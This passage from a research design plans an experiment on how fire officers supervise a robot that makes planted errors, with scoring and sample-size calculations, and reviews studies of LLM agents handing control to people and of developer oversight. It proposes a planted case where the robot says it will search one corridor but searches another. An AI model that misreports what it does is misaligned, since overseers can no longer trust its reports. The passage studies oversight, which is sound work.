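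Officers would first practise with a robot that makes no errors. The researchers would tell them that the robot can make mistakes, but not how often. The planned error rate of 25% is far higher than a fire service should accept, but a realistic rate would make the experiment too long. At 2%, an officer would need to supervise 1,200 decisions, or 20 hours of work, to encounter 24 errors. People probably catch more errors when errors are common, so the experiment could compare the two arrangements but not predict how many errors officers would catch in service.

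### Measuring what the officer adds

The primary measure would be the hit rate minus the false alarm rate:

detection score = share of errors stopped − share of sound decisions stopped

Each arrangement has two rounds, with 12 errors and 36 sound decisions in total. An officer who stops 5 of the errors and 4 of the sound decisions scores 42% − 11% = 31 points. An officer who approves everything scores 0, and one who rejects half of all decisions at random scores about 0. A decision counts as stopped only if the officer actively rejects it. Otherwise, an officer who ignored the robot during the approval rounds would appear to have caught every error.

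Each arrangement needs twelve errors because fewer would make each officer's score unreliable. Judging from the graph of interventions in the office fire, a typical participant had only about four decisions to take back. If someone catches 27% of errors on average, their hit rate over four errors would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. With 12 errors, the standard deviation falls to 13 points.

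After each round, the officer would review four of the decisions, including at least one error they had missed, if any. They would explain what they had noticed at the time and who should be held responsible for the result. The researchers would report these answers separately from the detection score, because an officer can be good at catching errors and still not accept responsibility for the ones they miss.

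### How many officers it would take

The calculation needs four assumptions:

- The smallest difference worth detecting between the two arrangements is 15 points, or nearly two errors out of 12.
- Officers' scores under each arrangement have a standard deviation of 30 points. The hit rate in the office fire had one of 29.70. Subtracting false alarms leaves it at 30 if the false alarm rate has a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.25 with the hit rate.
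- The same officer's scores under the two arrangements have a correlation of 0.5.
- The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

What matters in a within-subjects design is how much the difference between an officer's two scores varies from person to person:

standard deviation of the difference = 30 × √(2 × (1 − 0.5)) = 30

The number of officers then follows from a standard approximation for paired comparisons. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and represent the significance level and the 80% chance, and the 2 at the end corrects for small samples:

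n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) × 30 / 15)² + 2 ≈ 33.4

The experiment needs 34 officers. Four different orders of the rounds require a multiple of four, which makes 36, and recruiting 40 allows for one in ten to drop out. The result depends heavily on the smallest difference of interest:

| Smallest difference | Officers for an 80% chance | Officers for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 20 | 26 |
| 15 points | 34 | 44 |
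| 10 points | 73 | 97 |

The correlation of 0.5 is the least certain assumption, because the core studies do not report one for this kind of score. If it were 0.2, the experiment would need 53 officers instead of 34. A pilot with about ten officers would give a rough estimate, and the researchers could set a rule in advance for increasing the sample.

The design needs fewer experts, who are scarce, because each officer works under more than one arrangement. The same comparison would take 128 officers if each worked under only one. With 21 participants, as in the lay triage study, a within-subjects comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more.

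Forty officers would be too few for some other questions. Testing whether a heavy workload does more harm under one arrangement than the other would mean comparing differences between single rounds with six errors each. Detecting a 15-point effect of this kind would take about 65 officers, even if single-round scores were no noisier than two-round scores. The researchers should therefore name the comparison between approval and veto as primary before they begin, and treat the rest as exploratory.

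### When the agent is a language model

The robot in this design follows a script. The agents in the core studies were also rule-based, so the same situation always led to the same decision. An agent built on a language model is less predictable, which affects how it divides decisions and how researchers can test it.

In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied when such agents hand control to a person. They used a small maze rather than an emergency, and the four human players were among the paper's authors. The model and the person each had a figure in the maze. Only one figure could move per turn, and the team won when either reached the target. The model saw the whole maze and either moved its own figure or gave the move to the person, with or without a recommended direction.

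Each model first attempted 50 mazes alone. Three of the four solved at least 98% of them, while the fourth, Command R, solved 22%. With a human partner, the three strong models made nearly every first move when both figures were equally far from the target. When the person was closer, they left 77.5% to 82.5% of first moves to the person. Command R left 42.5% to the person when the person was closer and 55% when the distances were equal, so it did not seem to hand over moves because the person was better placed.

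The number of decisions an agent hands over is therefore hard to interpret by itself. An agent may involve people often because it recognises what they can contribute or because it cannot do the task. Li and colleagues could distinguish these reasons because they had tested each model alone and varied who was closer. An emergency experiment could instead vary who has the better information. In some events, only the officer would learn a victim's location by radio, and in others only the robot would detect it with a heat sensor. However, while the shortest route determines who should move in the maze, a robot with better information about a victim should not necessarily decide whether to risk a firefighter's life.

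In 480 games, no model gave away a first move without recommending a direction. In a maze this is harmless, since the person can ignore a bad tip. But an agent that hands over a moral decision with a recommendation may keep much of its influence over the result, as the biased triage advice did. Researchers who use such agents should test handovers with and without a recommendation.

The maze results also suggest that the models were unpredictable. When the person was closer, the two most selective models each gave away 33 of 40 first moves. Each model faced each of the ten mazes four times, once per player, and made its first choice before the player had acted. If a model always made the same choice in the same maze, its total would be a multiple of four. Since 33 is not, both models must have chosen differently across repeats of at least one maze, although nothing in it had changed.

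If a live agent had a 25% chance of getting each of 24 decisions wrong, most officers would face between 2 and 10 errors per round instead of exactly 6. This matters for the sample size because some officers would see too few errors for a reliable score. The researchers could run the language model many times beforehand, record its decisions and explanations, and show every officer the same selection of real errors. A recorded agent could not answer questions or respond to a correction, so a second experiment would have to test live supervision.

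### Lessons from software developers

Most evidence on how people oversee language-model agents at work comes from software development, which is not an emergency setting either. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The interviews date from July and August 2025, so they concern older agents.

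The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They set limits beforehand, planned the task with the agent, split it into small pieces and reviewed the result. When an agent went wrong, some found that restarting it with a better prompt was more reliable than correcting it. Most of this works because a developer can usually discard bad code. A fire commander cannot restart a search after the robot has left someone behind, so reviewing the result comes too late. Limits and joint planning would transfer better. Researchers could test them by letting officers decide beforehand which decisions the robot must always refer to them, which participants in the core experiments could not do.

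Several developers judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming that the agent had followed it. An experiment could therefore also plant an error in which the robot announces that it will search the north corridor first but searches the south corridor instead. Officers would miss this error if they read only the plan, but could catch it by following the map. Comparing this with errors in the plan itself would show whether officers supervise what the robot does or what it reports doing.

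Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. They describe approval fatigue, in which people who must approve step after step stop paying attention to what they approve. They recommend deliberate pauses at important points, rotating supervisors and practising the skills that the agent has taken over. The paper is a position paper that draws on automation research, not an experiment, and it does not establish how fast attention declines in an emergency.

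The search with planted errors could provide some evidence on this. If approval fatigue sets in within 24 minutes, officers should catch fewer errors in the second half of the approval rounds than in the first, provided that the errors in both halves are equally hard to spot. The researchers could ensure this by swapping the halves for every other officer. But they cannot learn from a single session what months of supervising a mostly reliable agent do to an officer's skills. They would have to retest the same officers after months of work with such an agent and compare them with colleagues who had not worked with one.
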